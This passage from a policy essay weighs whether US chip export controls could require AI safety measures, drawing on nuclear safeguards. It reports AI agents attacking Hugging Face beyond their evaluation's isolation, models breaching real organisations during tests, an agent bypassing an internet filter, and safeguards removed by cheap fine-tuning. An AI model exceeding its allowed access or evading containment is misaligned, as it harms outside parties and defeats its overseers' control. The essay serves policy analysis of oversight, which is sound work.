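| Developers' frameworks | Safeguards promised when a model reaches certain capabilities | Company levels, such as OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" | The company can rewrite its promises |
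| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI work | No levels for dangerous capabilities | A well-managed company can still release a dangerous model |

The EU code is the strongest candidate because a public authority backs it and it addresses the dangers most central to these proposals. But an American exporter that adopted it would be asking other countries to follow a European text that American companies can refuse to sign, as Meta did in 2025.

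A company can too easily change its own safety framework. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic weakened its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor.

A fixed list of safety requirements can also misdirect effort. Amodei writes that a company could easily spend 95% of its compliance effort on requirements that turn out to matter little. Burga prefers to state the goal and let companies choose how to reach it, because BIS would struggle to write precise specifications in advance. A supplier and a recipient could then disagree about whether the recipient had reached it. The nuclear suppliers also left "effective" undefined, but they added minimum measures in Annex C. A short equivalent for AI could require outside testing before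 release, prompt reporting of incidents and a tested way to shut a system down.

Exporters could grade these duties by the amount of computation used to train a model, as the EU's AI Act does. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. An H100 chip can perform very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. At that rate, a site with 750 chips would take a little over a year to reach the EU threshold, and a site with 16,000 would take about 18 days. An exporter could therefore apply stricter terms to the larger site with some confidence.

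Computing power is only a rough guide to danger. Belfield defends its use because regulators often learn what a model can do only after it has been trained. But AI developers keep getting more capable models from the same computing power, whereas the amount of plutonium in a bomb has changed little since 1978. A threshold that suits today's models could soon be too high, so suppliers would need to revise it far more often than they have revised Annex C.

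### What an inspector could observe

An inspector could check whether a developer has published its safety framework, whether outside experts tested the model before release, and whether the computing records match the training runs the company reported. None of these checks requires judging whether the model is safe. Belfield thinks this kind of monitoring would be manageable because only a few companies release frontier models, and they make large advances only every year or two.

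It is harder to observe whether the safeguards still work after the inspector leaves. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, or training it further, on only ten examples for less than $0.20. A recipient could pass a test and remove the safeguards the same day, using too little computing power to exceed any reporting threshold. A nuclear plant can also dismiss its guards after a visit, but that would be harder to hide.

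*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls rely on officials being able to verify who uses the chips and for what after the sale, but do not give them the means to do so. Chip records like those Gomes proposes would help officials work out how much training took place, but not what a model had learned.

Even the developer may not know what its systems are doing. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). An inspector who relied on OpenAI's reports would have learned nothing about the attack in the first week after it began.

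### Whether recipients would share the interest

A reactor accident usually hurts the recipient country first, but an AI system can cause harm on another continent while the country hosting the data centre gets the tax revenue and jobs. The host government may therefore have less reason to spend money on AI safety than on reactor safety.

O'Keefe answers that no country would be safe from the worst accidents, including a loss of control over AI systems. That gives every government an interest in safety, but only if it believes the danger is real. Governments agree far more about what a bomb's worth of stolen plutonium could do than about the danger of such AI accidents. Hatz's review also describes a model of technology races in which spending on safety can increase risk, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

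Companies have their own reasons to prevent accidents. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But it acted after the harm, and a competitor that hadn't been embarrassed in this way might have kept training.

Suppliers could also offer help, as the US Department of Energy did when it paid for fences and alarms at foreign reactors. But according to Hatz's review, sharing complex nuclear safety technology required close cooperation and trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. An American company might be reluctant to show a foreign competitor how it tests its models, even if the competitor's government asked for advice.

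### Demanding abroad what is voluntary at home

The United States would have trouble defending a strict safety condition if its own companies did not have to meet it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined in the Hugging Face attack. The agents were taking part in a cyber evaluation and were supposed to be isolated from one another. In the same month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

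The federal government's most prominent response was a voluntary accord that President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026 (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but has no legal force. If BIS asked a Malaysian company to make the same promises and cut off its chip supply when it broke them, the company would face a penalty that the accord does not impose on its American competitors.

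Suppliers can still make unequal demands. Nuclear recipients had to accept safeguards that the nuclear-weapon states did not, and many accepted because they wanted the goods. Physical protection was less one-sided. American teams criticised security at foreign reactors, but the NRC also required guards and barriers at American plants.

In practice, a condition on exports would also miss most of the world's AI supercomputing power. Gomes cites data from Epoch AI, a research group, showing that the United States has about three-quarters of it. American companies run some of the largest data centres abroad as well, and they could avoid the condition by doing their riskiest work in the United States.

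The best reply is that binding rules are beginning to appear. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models sold in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks, wherever they are based. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could begin enforcing these duties with fines in August 2026. Amodei lists laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to be open about their safety procedures. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

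These laws would support a modest condition now. An exporter could reasonably ask recipients to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, since many American developers already have to. The exporter would find it much harder to demand that a foreign regulator approve each model before release. Amodei says the state laws are not enough and wants the US government to have the power to block dangerous models. If Congress gave it that power, the exporter could ask recipients for the same.

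The 2011 enrichment rules, which use the supplier's own security as the benchmark for the recipient's, are one possible model for drafting such a condition. A similar clause for AI safety would become stricter as American law did, and it would embarrass a supplier that had no rules of its own to use as the benchmark.

### Whether security terms could grow into safety terms

The first reason to expect this is that some measures serve both security and safety. For example, limits on outgoing traffic that slow down a thief copying model weights also make it harder for an AI agent to attack outside systems. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training got past such a filter and queried an outside chatbot. An auditor testing the filter for security reasons might have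 found the weakness first.

Security terms have also expanded before. The nuclear standard at first covered mainly theft, and later also sabotage, whose victims may live far from the supplier. In the Diffusion Rule, BIS had already put security and use into one application. Companies in most countries that wanted more chips had to accept the security terms and, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains, give assurances about how they would use the chips. Once auditors visit a data centre regularly, a supplier can add a question about incidents or shutdown tests with little extra work.

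Nuclear suppliers have never extended their security condition to how a recipient runs its power reactors. Security and safety conditions also affect the recipient differently, because good security protects a company's most valuable property, while a safety rule may stop it from selling its product. A company could therefore welcome security advice but strongly oppose a safety rule that delays its next model.

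Security can even hinder safety. A company that keeps its models secret to protect them from spies may give the same reason for refusing independent testers, and a government that classifies its security rules cannot easily publish what went wrong.

A supplier may also prefer to use its leverage for something else. In August 2025 the US government allowed Nvidia and AMD to sell certain chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, according to Gomes. The draft terms that Alper and Nellis described for Reuters in March 2026, which covered exports of 200,000 chips or more, also included no safety rules for the recipient's AI developers.

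Security terms are therefore more likely to expand to include containment, logging and incident reports than approval of models. Those three measures help a supplier protect its technology, so an agency such as BIS could justify requiring them under its existing purpose. Approving models would require a regulator that can judge them, and the United States would first have to decide whether it wanted one at home.
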